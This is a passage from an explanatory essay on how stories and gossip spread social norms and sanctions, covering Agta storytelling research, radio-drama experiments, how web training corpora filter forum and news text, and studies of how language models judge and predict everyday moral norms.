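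Stories about the past have one advantage over fresh gossip as a source of information about sanctions. Ruth couldn't tell Ines what would happen to Karl, but someone telling the story of a marriage 30 years later knows how it turned out. The judgement may be harder to make out because the storyteller doesn't state it. Listeners have to infer it from the laughter and the discussion afterwards, but people may laugh at a man who hid his meat because they think he was a fool or because they wish they had thought of it.

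### Stories about birds, ants and the moon

In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (2017), Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues studied the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering in the north-east Philippines. They asked three elders for stories they normally told to children and to each other, and heard four over three nights. The characters were animals, the sun, the moon and a giant. None was Agta, so the stories did not expose anyone in camp by name.

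In one story, the male sun and the female moon fight over which of them should light the sky. The moon proves as strong as the sun, and they agree to take turns. In another, a wild pig carries its injured friend, a seacow, to the sea so they can keep racing each other. In the third, a monkey leads the other animals in tricking a dangerous giant into a cave full of bees and ants. The monkey's friends congratulate him, then remind him that the monkey-eating eagle could still catch him, much as the Ju/'hoansi humble their big shots. Smith and colleagues see these stories as lessons in equality between the sexes, friendship and cooperation.

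Smith and colleagues' reading of the fourth story as being about social equality and group cohesion is less convincing. A winged ant decides that she is no friend of wingless ants. The bird, wasp, mosquito and butterfly all turn her away, and when she goes home the other ants welcome her as their queen. A child might equally conclude from this that snobbery does no lasting harm.

*Solving Friction with Fiction* (ProSocial World, 2017), an account of the research by one of the team, includes an Andamanese story that ends with a member of the group being punished for breaking a rule, which none of the four stories does. Two birds, Ta Mita and Ta Koio, hunt together and kill many pigs. While Mita is away looking for cane to tie up the pigs, Koio carries them all up a tree. Mita and his children have nothing to eat, so they go fishing. Burning resin falls on them, and they discover Koio cooking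 above. Mita plants sharpened stakes around the tree, makes it sink into the ground and wakes Koio with a splash of water. Koio jumps in fright, lands on the stakes and dies.

This story includes the act, the judgement and the consequence. The consequence is probably much harsher than anything that would happen in a real camp, so a listener learns how seriously to take the rule about sharing meat but not what people actually do to someone who breaks it. She also learns nothing about how often real people steal, because the thief is invented, so a story about a greedy bird doesn't weaken her belief in the rule the way the bare news about Karl could.

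Ruth could also tell the story of Koio at the next supper, with Karl at the table. Anyone who knew about the three portions might take it as a remark about him, while everybody else would hear only a story about a bird. Karl could hardly object without admitting that it fitted him. Used this way, an invented story comes close to a direct sanction. The Ju/'hoansi storytellers seem to have avoided doing this at night, when they took care not to lower anyone's standing.

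Smith and colleagues compared the Agta stories with others from Asian and African foragers. They collected 89 stories from seven societies and classified about 70% as having social content, meaning the stories set out how people should behave towards others. The next most common subject was natural phenomena, at 39% (a story could have several subjects). These percentages may not reflect what people usually tell each other. Ethnographers choose which stories to write down, and Smith and colleagues searched the literature particularly for stories about norms. Their social category was also broad, including sex roles and dealings with outsiders as well as cooperation and punishment.

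The norms in a story need not be egalitarian. According to Smith and colleagues, most stories among the Bantu of southern Africa, who are not foragers, help preserve the leader's authority. If stories spread norms, they can presumably spread deference to a leader as effectively as equality.

### Rice and reputations in 18 camps

To find out whether storytelling is associated with cooperation, Smith and colleagues asked 297 people in 18 Agta camps to name the best storytellers in their camp. People could name as many as they liked. The researchers then calculated what proportion of the camp had named the average member. In a camp of ten whose members received an average of two nominations each, the proportion would be 0.2. Across the 18 camps, the proportion ranged from 0.03 to 0.21, with a mean of 0.1.

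The researchers measured cooperation with a game played for rice, which the Agta value highly but don't grow. Each of 290 adults sat in private with photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token per photograph. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, about a meal. Players decided, one token at a time, whether to keep the rice or give it to a particular camp-mate. The researchers promised to keep these choices secret and handed out the rice before leaving. On average, players kept 62.6% of it.

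People gave away more rice in camps with more storyteller nominations. After Smith and colleagues controlled for camp size, how closely related the members were and which of two municipalities they lived in, a rise of one percentage point in the storyteller measure, such as from 0.10 to 0.11, was associated with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in the share of rice given away.

The highest and lowest camps were 18 points apart on the storyteller measure, which implies a difference of about 39 points in giving. If people in a camp with an average score gave away the average 37.4%, people in the lowest camp would give about 22% and people in the highest about 61%. It would be remarkable for a few good storytellers to make nearly as much difference as the threat of losing earnings did in Feinberg's public goods game, where players who could both gossip and vote people out contributed about 42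 points more than players who could do neither.

The estimate is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.5 to 3.8 points, or 9 to 69 points between the extreme camps. Everyone in a camp has the same storyteller score, so the comparison effectively rests on 18 camps, not 290 people. With a margin of error this wide, the slope had to be at least about 1.7, or 30 points between the extremes, to reach statistical significance. If the true difference were 10 or 15 points, a study of this size would usually miss it, and any statistically significant estimate would exaggerate it.

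### What else could explain the link

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are largely correlational. People in cooperative camps may tell more stories because they get on well and spend more evenings together. The researchers partly tested this in 11 camps where they knew how often people interacted, and the link between storytelling and cooperation held when they accounted for that. But this sample is even smaller than the full sample of 18 camps, and people can meet often without getting on.

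Another difficulty is that people could name any number of storytellers, so a camp's storytelling score depends partly on how willing its members were to praise one another. In some camps everybody named someone, while in at least one other 62.5% of people named no one. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that some camps had better storytellers. It could also mean that some camps were friendlier, and people who readily praise their camp-mates may also readily give them rice. If camps that named more good fishers and healers were just as generous, storytelling would have no special link to generosity.

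Reputation for storytelling skill is only an indirect measure of how many stories people hear. In one camp, Smith and colleagues found that the fishing reputations of 16 people matched their catches well, but they had no comparable measure for storytelling. They noticed that many of the people with high reputations as storytellers were the most engaging during the fieldwork, and they recommend that future studies measure how much storytelling happens in each camp.

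One of the study's results suggests a simpler explanation for why camps with more good storytellers were more generous. In the rice game, skilled storytellers were more likely than others to receive rice. Players may have given rice to storytellers because they liked them, and a camp with many good storytellers has more such people to give to. Giving would then be higher in those camps even if the stories had taught nobody anything about sharing.

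Pocket's *The Desirability of Storytellers* recounts that the researchers first wanted to know what qualities the Agta value in each other. They asked about hunting, fishing, foraging, medical knowledge and influence, and added storytelling "almost as an afterthought". Andrea Migliano, who led the project, said that the team compared the camps "without really expecting to find anything", a remark reprinted in Archaeology Magazine's *Hunter-Gatherer Storytelling May Have Promoted Cooperation* (2017). A team that asks about six qualities has several chances to find one that correlates with generosity, so the study's p = 0.012 is weaker evidence than it would be for a hypothesis chosen in advance. However, because the researchers expected to find nothing, they had little reason to steer the analysis towards a result.

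As of 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison in another foraging population. Smith and colleagues suggested following camps over time to see whether cooperation changes when skilled storytellers arrive or leave, though they thought this would be very demanding. They also proposed a simpler experiment of telling people a story about cooperation and seeing whether they then cooperate more.

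### Why people want to live with storytellers

Smith and colleagues give another argument that storytelling benefits a camp. If it were only a by-product of cooperation, they reason, people would choose their companions for other qualities, such as skill at finding food. They asked 291 Agta to name up to five people they would most like to live with, and compared the answers with people's reputations. They classed 125 of the 324 people they assessed as skilled storytellers because they received more nominations for storytelling than their camp's average.

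The odds that a person would choose a given camp-mate were 1.95 times as high if the camp-mate was a skilled storyteller, after allowing for kinship, age, sex, distance between houses and other reputations. If somebody had a 10% chance of choosing a poor storyteller, the chance of choosing a skilled one would be about 18%. The odds were 1.5 times as high for a camp-mate with a reputation for fishing, and 2.02 times as high for a parent, child or sibling. So the Agta seem to value a good storyteller about as much as a close relative, and somewhat more than a good fisher.

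This shows that storytellers are popular, but not that people like them for making the camp more cooperative. The Agta share food widely, so a good fisher benefits everyone, but people may still prefer to live with someone who makes the evenings enjoyable. Storytellers may also have useful knowledge. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* cites a Yokuts story in which Jack Rabbit teaches people to make fire by striking a certain kind of white rock over the inner bark of an oak. Smith and colleagues accept that people might value storytellers for practical knowledge or for entertainment. Practical knowledge probably matters more in some societies than in others, since Wiessner found little information about the environment in the Ju/'hoansi's night stories.

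Popularity might explain why people become good storytellers, even though practice takes time and everyone in camp can enjoy the stories, including those who never tell one. Gossipers face much the same problem, and Pan and her colleagues argued that people treat a known gossip well. Smith and colleagues likewise argue that storytellers gain from the support of their camp-mates. Skilled storytellers had on average 0.53 more living children than others, after adjustment for age, sex and camp (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.96).

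The researchers treat this as evidence that natural selection could favour storytelling. But having more children could also make people better storytellers, because parents get more practice, and the elders' stories were ones they normally told to children. People from large families might also get more votes from relatives, but Smith and colleagues found no sign of this, since skilled storytellers were no more closely related to their camp-mates than other people were. Even a real advantage among the Agta today would be only indirect evidence about early humans. According to Peaceful Societies, a website at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, Wiessner gives a similar warning about her own work, saying that nobody can infer the habits of people who lived 400,000 years ago from a foraging camp in 1974.

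### Hearing a story together

Smith and colleagues think that stories promote cooperation by creating common knowledge. People may all be willing to cooperate and still fail because each doubts that the others will. The example in ProSocial World is a boat with two rowers who have one oar each. Neither gains by sitting idle while the other rows, since the boat will only go in circles. But neither has a reason to start rowing unless the other also knows what to do.

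A sharing game shows how much confidence this can require. Ines and Karl each have some food and decide whether to share or keep it without knowing what the other will do. The table gives Ines's payoff, and Karl's works the same way.

| | Karl shares | Karl keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ines shares | 4 | 0 |
| Ines keeps | 3 | 3 |

If the chance that Karl shares is p, Ines can expect 4p from sharing and 3 from keeping, so she does better to share only if p exceeds 3/4. Even if she thought there was a 70% chance that Karl would share, she would still do better to keep. If each expects the other to share, both will share and get 4. If each expects the other to keep, both will keep and get 3, although they would prefer the other outcome.

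Now suppose that people share only if they have heard a certain story and expect the other person to share too. A storyteller goes from hut to hut and reaches 60% of the camp. A listener who meets a random camp-mate knows there is only about a 60% chance that he has heard the story. That is below the 3/4 she needs to share, so she keeps her food. If the same 60% hear the story around one fire, they can see who else is there, so they can share with one another and keep their food when they meet anyone else.

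Suppose Ines and Karl have both heard the story, but Karl thinks there is only a 60% chance that Ines has. He will keep his food, and if Ines realises this, she will keep hers, even though she knows he has heard the story. Doubts about what others know, or about what they think others know, can therefore stop two willing people from sharing. A story told around a fire removes most of these doubts because everybody can see everybody else listening.

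People may hear a story together and still expect one another to ignore it. The mechanism works only if the story changes what people think others will do. Smith and colleagues recorded how much rice people gave but did not record how much they expected their camp-mates to give.

The rice game also differs from the sharing game, in which Ines gains by sharing her food if Karl shares his. A player who gave away a token in the rice game had one meal less whatever anybody else did, and her camp-mates were not supposed to learn her choice. Confidence that others will give therefore gives a selfish player no reason to do the same. It may still encourage people who like to share when they think others are sharing, and the Agta may well feel that way. But then the explanation depends on that preference as well as on common knowledge.

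Karl's behaviour at the supper was closer to the rice game. He may have known that everyone expected him to take one portion, but he still gained by taking three. A story told to the whole street would not have removed that incentive, although it might have made the others more confident about complaining.

### Radio dramas heard alone or together

Experiments with broadcast dramas give better causal evidence than the Agta camps do, though in very different settings. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck compared two groups of radio listeners in Rwanda over a year. One group heard a soap opera about two fictional Rwandan communities, with messages about reducing prejudice, violence and trauma. The other heard a soap opera about health. The first group's behaviour and perceptions of social norms changed in areas including intermarriage, open dissent,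 trust and cooperation.

Paluck also found that listeners' personal beliefs changed little, as one would expect if the drama worked mainly by changing what they thought other people accepted. Similarly, Ines might think the one-portion rule petty but still follow it because she has learned from Ruth's gossip that others on the street take it seriously.

Because the comparison group also listened to a drama, the differences presumably came from the content and not from the pleasure of following a serial. Group discussion and emotion seem to have played a part, so the drama may have worked partly by getting people to talk about it. But the experiment did not compare people who listened together with people who listened alone.

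In a 2019 study in Mexico, Arias compared private with public listening to an audio soap opera. Kumar, in *How Media Influence Social Norms*, describes the setting as a small, rural, indigenous community in Oaxaca, where violence against women was a problem. Arias and a regional organisation produced the hour-long programme for the community in 2013. Some residents received it on CD, to listen to privately. Others could hear it as a public broadcast, and Arias invited some people to listen together at a community meeting. He then surveyed 340 people in 200 households.

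Arias found no evidence that the programme persuaded people who heard it privately. When it was public, it increased rejection of violence against women and support for gender equality. Since the programme was the same, its content alone can't account for the difference. The public version sometimes had an effect without people attending a meeting, which suggests that knowing one's neighbours are listening too can be enough. This fits the calculation about the fire and the huts better than anything in the Agta data does.

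The study covered only one community, and Arias relied partly on what he calls a plausibly natural experiment, so who heard what was not fully random. The lack of a detectable effect of private listening among 340 people doesn't mean there was none. Because the results come from a survey, some people may also have given answers they now thought their neighbours would approve of. That would be a sign that they saw the norm differently, but it wouldn't show that anyone had become less violent.

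The public version also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which Arias had not expected. They should have become more hopeful if they had learned that their neighbours would now oppose it. Perhaps the drama convinced them both that others disapproved of the violence and that it was more common than they had thought.

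## What sanction information web text keeps and loses

The people in Oaxaca who heard the soap opera in public knew that their neighbours were hearing it too. A language model gets only text, and developers throw away most of the text they collect. They usually start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages and notes that it leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Ruth's complaint about Karl may end up in a training corpus if she posts it on an open forum, but it won't be in Common Crawl if she posts it in the street's private chat group.

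### How much of a corpus is forum talk, blogs and news

Nobody seems to have measured how much of a web corpus is gossip, but several groups have sorted pages by format. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, took 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, removed junk and duplicates, and classified the remaining 200 billion. They used a large language model to label sample pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate it. When the larger model was confident, the two agreed on a page's format 92% of the time.

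The researchers also looked at what happens when developers keep only the "best" 30 billion tokens, using two popular filters. FineWeb-Edu favours pages that a model rates as educational, while the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
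| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| These four together | 41.0% | 28.5% | 44.9% |

These categories do not measure gossip. Personal blogs include blogs about sourdough, and forum discussions include arguments about graphics cards. Much of the news is about other things too. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) found that sport was the most common news topic in most of the South Slavic web corpora it describes. Gossip also appears in formats outside the table, such as memoirs and customer reviews. Each page gets only one label, so a news article with 200 angry comments may count only as news.

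Topic labels help a little in estimating how much of the corpus is gossip. Wettig and colleagues put 4.8% of the corpus under "social life" and 3.1% under "crime and law", and found that topic and format were close to independent overall. If they were fully independent, forum and comment pages about social life would make up 8.3% of 4.8%, or about 0.4% of the corpus. That is probably too low, since people often go to forums to discuss their relationships. But 0.4% of 200 billion tokens is still 800 million, or roughly 600 million words. At 150 words a minute, 52 minutes of gossip a day, the average in Robbins's recordings, comes to about 200 million words over 70 years. Even if only a third of those forum pages were gossip, this fairly small corpus would hold about a lifetime's worth.

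Other corpora give different shares. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) applied the same classifiers to 15 million documents from FineWeb, another open corpus, and found 17.4% news articles and 15.6% personal blogs. Part of the difference may come from counting documents instead of tokens, which gives short articles more weight. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) list 314 billion tokens of discussion and 404 billion of news in an English corpus whose nine main categories total about 2.8 trillion. Discussion is therefore roughly 11% and news 14%, though a page could have several labels or none. In *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), a rough classifier put news at 28% of the Common Crawl portion. Forum talk thus seems to be around a tenth of English web text before quality filtering, while estimates for news vary much more.

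All these figures come from open corpora. Companies that release a model's weights rarely say what they trained it on, according to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI's paper on its 24-trillion-token corpus.

### One forum thread, from page to training text

Suppose Ruth describes the supper on an open forum where readers judge other people's conduct. Forty people reply, and some begin with a standard abbreviation for their verdict. "Greedy, and he knew it" gets 900 votes, while "Maybe he was just hungry" gets two. The forum labels the post with the verdict that Karl was in the wrong. A moderator deletes a reply that threatens him. A week later, Ruth adds that the organisers have left Karl off next month's list.

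Developers first run software that extracts the text and tries to discard menus, buttons and advertisements. Ruth's story and the replies are ordinary sentences, so they will usually survive. A verdict that a reader typed will survive with the reply, but the forum's own label may disappear along with the menus. The vote counts could also disappear, making the two replies look equally popular, or the number 900 may remain with nothing to show what it counts. If the forum lists the most popular replies first, their order may still indicate which got more votes. *Essential-Web v1.0* labels pages for both leftover page elements and missing content.

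Removing a comment is a direct sanction, but the text may record very little of it. If the page shows only a removal notice, readers learn that a moderator or someone else removed the comment but have to guess what it said. If the moderator added "no threats", the page also records the judgement behind the removal. If a moderator deletes a whole thread before Common Crawl copies it, the crawl records neither the comments nor the sanction. A corpus therefore underrepresents the talk that forums punish.

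Ruth's update is at risk for a different reason. If she posts it as a new thread, it becomes a separate document, and a model may never meet it together with the original story. If she adds it to the old page, there may be two versions of the page in circulation, and developers try to remove near-duplicates. *Essential-Web v1.0* describes a common method. Software converts each page into a set of short numerical fingerprints, arranges them in 14 groups of nine, and treats two pages as duplicates if all nine match in any group. If s is the share of distinct word sequences that the pages have in common, the chance of a match is

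1 − (1 − s⁹)¹⁴.

If the original page has 1,000 distinct sequences and Ruth's update adds 100, s is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91, and the software will almost certainly treat the versions as duplicates. If the update had doubled the length of the page, s would be 0.5 and the chance would be only about 3%. So a brief update, such as "they've dropped him from the list", is the most likely to be lost, though the software may happen to keep the newer version. Essential AI reduced the risk by looking for near-duplicates only within each of its 101 crawls and removing only exact copies across crawls, so two versions from different crawls could both be kept.

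Essential AI also filtered pages by their words. It rejected pages with fewer than 50 words, which would exclude a short complaint that nobody answered. It also rejected pages with more than ten words from a list of obscenities, unless they looked like mathematics or code. Because this limit is a count and not a proportion, long discussions are more likely to exceed it. If people swear once every 200 words, a thread of 1,000 words contains five obscenities and is kept, but one of 3,000 words contains 15 and is rejected. So the more people swear at Karl in a thread, the less likely the corpus is to contain any of their disapproval, or Ruth's account of what he did. Another rule rejects very repetitive pages, so a long run of identical one-line verdicts might also be excluded.

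Essential AI began with 248.4 billion pages and kept 23.6 billion, though most of the pages it removed were duplicates or in other languages. Quality filters can then remove much more. Figures from Wettig and colleagues imply that FineWeb-Edu kept about 8% of the tokens from comment sections and forums, while DCLM kept about 22%. For pages about social life, in any format, the shares were about 4% and 14%. A developer who picks one filter over the other, perhaps with science questions in mind, changes the amount of text about people's conduct available for training a model by a factor of about three.

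A thread that passes every filter may still reach the model in pieces. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports a context limit of 8,192 tokens, or around 6,000 words, for most of the training. In a longer thread, the last replies can end up in a different piece of text from the story they judge. A later training stage uses longer documents, but it is far smaller.

The act and some of the judgement in Ruth's report have a fair chance of being kept together. The consequence is the most likely of the three parts to be lost, because it comes later and often appears somewhere else.

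### Approval that shapes a corpus from outside

Votes can affect which text goes into training data and how it is ordered, even when the votes don't appear in the text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only pages whose links had earned at least three karma, a score based on users' votes. For LLaMA (2023), Meta sorted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, from highest to lowest score.

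Approving of a page is different from approving of the conduct it describes. People may vote for a link about a corrupt mayor because they are angry with him. A karma threshold would then bring in more stories about misconduct, but a model couldn't infer from the threshold whether the voters admired or despised the mayor. Scores on answers are closer to a judgement of the text itself, but on a programming question they mostly reflect whether the answer worked.

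Open corpora now rely more on classifiers. The DCLM filter learned partly from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so that forum's habits still have some influence on what counts as good text. This may help explain why the filter increases the share of forum pages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources of the main pretraining mix for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They are the web pages that the DCLM filter ranked in the top 10%, academic papers, mathematics, code and Wikipedia-style reference works. The mix has no separate forum collection, so forum talk can enter only through the web pages. *Olmo 3* divides its web text by topic and quality but not by format, so its developers can adjust the amount of crime or politics more directly than the amount of forum talk.

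Benchmark scores give developers another reason to cut this material. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one category of text at a time and compared them on nine standard tests. The models trained on news and on forum discussion did poorly, although those trained on opinion pieces did surprisingly well. Adding discussion to a good mixture also lowered the average score. But the tests mostly covered science, general knowledge and common sense, and only one was about social situations. Narrative text, which includes news and blogs, helped with that sort of question. A developer who drops news and forums to raise the average could remove much of what a model might learn about sanctions, and these tests would hardly show the loss.

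### A scandal in the news

News reports lose less in extraction because journalists put the important facts into sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) reports that the New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding evidence about its use of their articles. The text includes the alleged act, the publishers' judgement that OpenAI "chose obstruction", and OpenAI's denial. The consequence is only a request, because the judge had not yet decided whether to penalise the company. The article also describes a finished case, with more detail about what the offence cost than most forum threads give. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion for training on pirated copies of their work, which is about 0.16% of the $965 billion valuation the article gives for the company.

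The outcome of an unfinished case will appear in a later article, which is a separate document, as Ruth's update might be. But journalists usually repeat the background, which Ruth might not do, so the later article is likely to state the act again along with the penalty.

The main weakness of news as a record of sanctions is the choice of cases. Editors prefer the unusual, and a case is easier to report once a court or an employer has acted. Suppose that 1,000 club treasurers steal from the till in a year and that 50 of them are punished. Newspapers report half of the punished cases and one in a hundred of the rest. That makes 25 stories that end in punishment and about ten that don't. If p is the true rate of punishment and punished cases are r times as likely to be reported, the share of stories with a punishment is

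pr / (pr + 1 − p).

With p = 0.05 and r = 50, this is about 72%. The numbers are invented, but a strong preference for punished cases will always have this effect. Someone who took the stories as a fair sample would think that most thieving treasurers get caught, even if every report were accurate.

When many newspapers print the same agency story, removing duplicates may leave only one copy in a corpus. This prevents a popular story from swamping the others, but it also loses the number of copies, which is a crude record of which stories seemed worth repeating and a clue to how much people cared.

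Forums have a different bias because people seldom ask strangers to judge a case when the answer is obvious. A forum for verdicts probably has few threads about whether it is wrong to burgle a neighbour and many about weddings and shared kitchens. Disagreement in the replies would then overstate how much people disagree about conduct in general. The person who posts also tells only one side, and the person being judged may not know that the thread exists.

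### What seldom gets written down

Web text leaves out offences that nobody discusses and nearly all spoken gossip. The missing gossip is a serious gap because people tell friends things they would not publish. Some of it reaches the web second-hand, such as when a blogger recounts what a sister-in-law said, but the blogger has already chosen the memorable parts.

Quiet sanctions are even less likely to leave a record. If Ines stops inviting Karl to things, she has no reason to announce it, and he may not realise he has missed anything. Avoidance was a common response in the diary study by Molho and colleagues, but web text probably misses most of it, just as Wiessner's notes on Ju/'hoansi conversations did.

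As a result, the consequences in a corpus are probably more dramatic than those in ordinary life. Arrests, sackings and bans generate text, while a cooler greeting doesn't. Someone who knew only the web might suppose that minor offences, such as taking too much at supper, lead either to notoriety or to no punishment at all. Fiction and personal writing partly correct this. Novelists describe slights in detail, and people who have lost their friends write about it, sometimes at length. Blogs are also the largest format in Wettig's corpus. But these accounts come mostly from people who noticed the slight and minded it, and who often can't say which act, if any, they are being punished for.

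### Disputes over access to forums and news

Forum and news companies are now trying to control who can train on their text. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, claiming that the company had copied its users' posts in breach of its terms. Anthropic argued that these were really copyright claims and belonged in federal court, but on 30 March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent the case back to a California state court, as Mondaq's *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not* (2026) explains. In September, a judge let Reddit's main claims go ahead without deciding whether Anthropic was liable, according to National Law Review's *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth* (2026). (That account names a federal court, which is hard to square with the ruling in March.)

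A second Reddit suit alleges that the scraping company SerpApi took Reddit posts from Google's search results and that the AI company Perplexity obtained them, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). On 31 July 2026 a judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss the suit, Weld reported in *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* (2026). Critics think Reddit is claiming too much. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick sees such cases as part of an effort to close off the open web and charge for access.

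The publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which The New York Times began in late 2023, depends on whether training on news articles is "fair use" under American copyright law. In September 2026 the US government sided with OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that by 2 November the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and still waiting for a ruling.

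None of these rulings has settled what developers may use, and it is hard to tell how much text has already disappeared from new corpora. Old text is easier to keep because many groups have their own copies. Essential AI's corpus draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024. If forums and newspapers shut out crawlers from now on, open corpora would still contain plenty of old disapproval but less and less recent disapproval, which would matter most for norms that are changing.

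Licences could also widen the gap between companies and outside researchers. Reddit says that Google and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, have agreements to use its content. If such agreements include votes, removals and thread structure, licence holders may have a much fuller record of what people approved and punished than anyone reconstructing it from Common Crawl. The terms would also determine whether anyone else could check what the licence holders' models were trained on.

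## What next-word prediction can learn from recorded disapproval

Suppose the filters keep all of Ruth's thread, with her story followed by the forty replies. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the thread, and the training software then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model can learn something about the rule Karl broke without being told that he broke it, because the rule helps to predict what readers write.

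### How much a verdict is worth

Researchers measure the loss on a prediction in *bits*. The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. It is zero when p is 1, and each halving of p adds one bit.

Suppose that 30% of the verdicts on a forum blame the person who wrote the post. A model that knows only this will give a blaming verdict a probability of 0.3 every time, at an average cost of

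−0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits per verdict.

A second model has also learned what people on the forum object to. In each case it assigns a probability of 0.95 to one verdict, and that verdict is correct 95% of the time. Its loss is 0.07 bits when it is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, or about 0.29 bits on average. Because training reduces this loss, it pushes the first model towards the second.

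Confidence lowers a model's loss only if it is justified. If the second model were right only 80% of the time, its average loss would be about 0.92 bits, which is higher than if it had predicted the base rate. So training also rewards a model for predicting how much readers will disagree. If readers would split evenly over Karl, predicting an even split gives the lowest average loss.

Verdicts make up very little of a thread. If Ruth's story has 400 words and each reply has 50, the thread comes to around 3,200 tokens, and verdicts would be just over 1% of them even if every reply opened with a one-token verdict. Most verdicts would also be easy to predict from the earlier ones, without the rule. Suppose 30% of threads go against the author and each reply matches its thread's overall view nine times out of ten. A model that hasn't learned the norm about suppers would start with a 30% probability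 that the thread goes against the author, but after two blaming replies it could raise that to 97%. Learning the norm beforehand can therefore reduce the model's total loss on a thread's verdicts by at most 0.88 bits on average, however many people reply.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, report a loss of about 2.6 per token for a small base model on ordinary web text, or 3.75 bits if they used the usual natural logarithms. At that rate, the total loss over the whole thread is about 12,000 bits, and predicting its verdict reduces that total by less than one part in 10,000.

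The model probably learns more from the rest of the replies. One reader writes that there was "one each", another that somebody must have gone without, and a third calls Karl greedy. A model that has learned that people object to extra portions will assign all these words a higher probability. Doubling a word's probability saves one bit, so if knowing the rule did that for 50 words in the thread, it would save 50 bits. That is still a small amount, but a corpus contains many threads, and the same knowledge helps predict text in letters to newspapers, novels and advice columns.

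Training rewards any other useful clue just as much. If people who are in the wrong tend to write defensively, a model can improve its predictions by learning to recognise a defensive tone, without learning anything about portions.

### Verdicts on new threads

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much such clues influence verdicts. They took 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Four assistants, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged each post and then altered versions of it.

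Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about the rate expected from chance, since the assistants disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's typical language, changed 24.3%. The conflict was the same, so the assistants must have been responding partly to how the author told it. Verdicts were least stable when the assistants had blamed nobody.

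The assistants also responded to other people's reported opinions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line saying that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, the assistants tended to blame her more. Adding a line in which she justified herself often had the same effect. Human readers might react the same way, so these responses aren't necessarily mistakes. But they mean that an assistant can reach a correct verdict by using the judgement already in a story rather than knowledge of the norm.

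The instructions mattered most. On a sample of 1,200 posts and altered posts, the verdict often changed when the assistant was told to give it before rather than after its explanation, or when the instructions were removed. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same under all three procedures. A single score for how well a model predicts a forum would therefore depend heavily on how the researchers asked. These assistants were also saying who was at fault, which is a different task from predicting what the forum would say, because an assistant could predict that readers would blame the author and still excuse her.

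In forum tests, a model may also have seen the thread in training. If it has memorised that readers condemned Karl, it can repeat their verdict without being able to judge a guest who takes three slices of pie at another supper. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reduced this risk by using posts from January to March 2025, after the date when many developers say they stopped collecting text.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes a different way of handling older posts. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each post without the forum's language, and the same model was then asked three times whether the result came from r/AmItheAsshole. The study kept only the 7.2% of posts that the model never recognised, which left 1,618 dilemmas. This filter is strict, but it doesn't test whether a model remembers a post. A model can recognise the forum's typical subjects in a post it has never seen, and it might have learned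 from a thread it doesn't recognise. The remaining dilemmas may also be unusual, which would make them a poor guide to how well models predict the forum as a whole.

### Predicting what people find appropriate

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents judge plain situations with no narrator. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of 555 scenarios, which combine 37 behaviours with 15 settings, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

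The model's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. None of the 555 participants came that close. When the researchers rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, as participants had to do with their ratings, it still beat 553 of them. Three later models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each beat at least 96% of participants.

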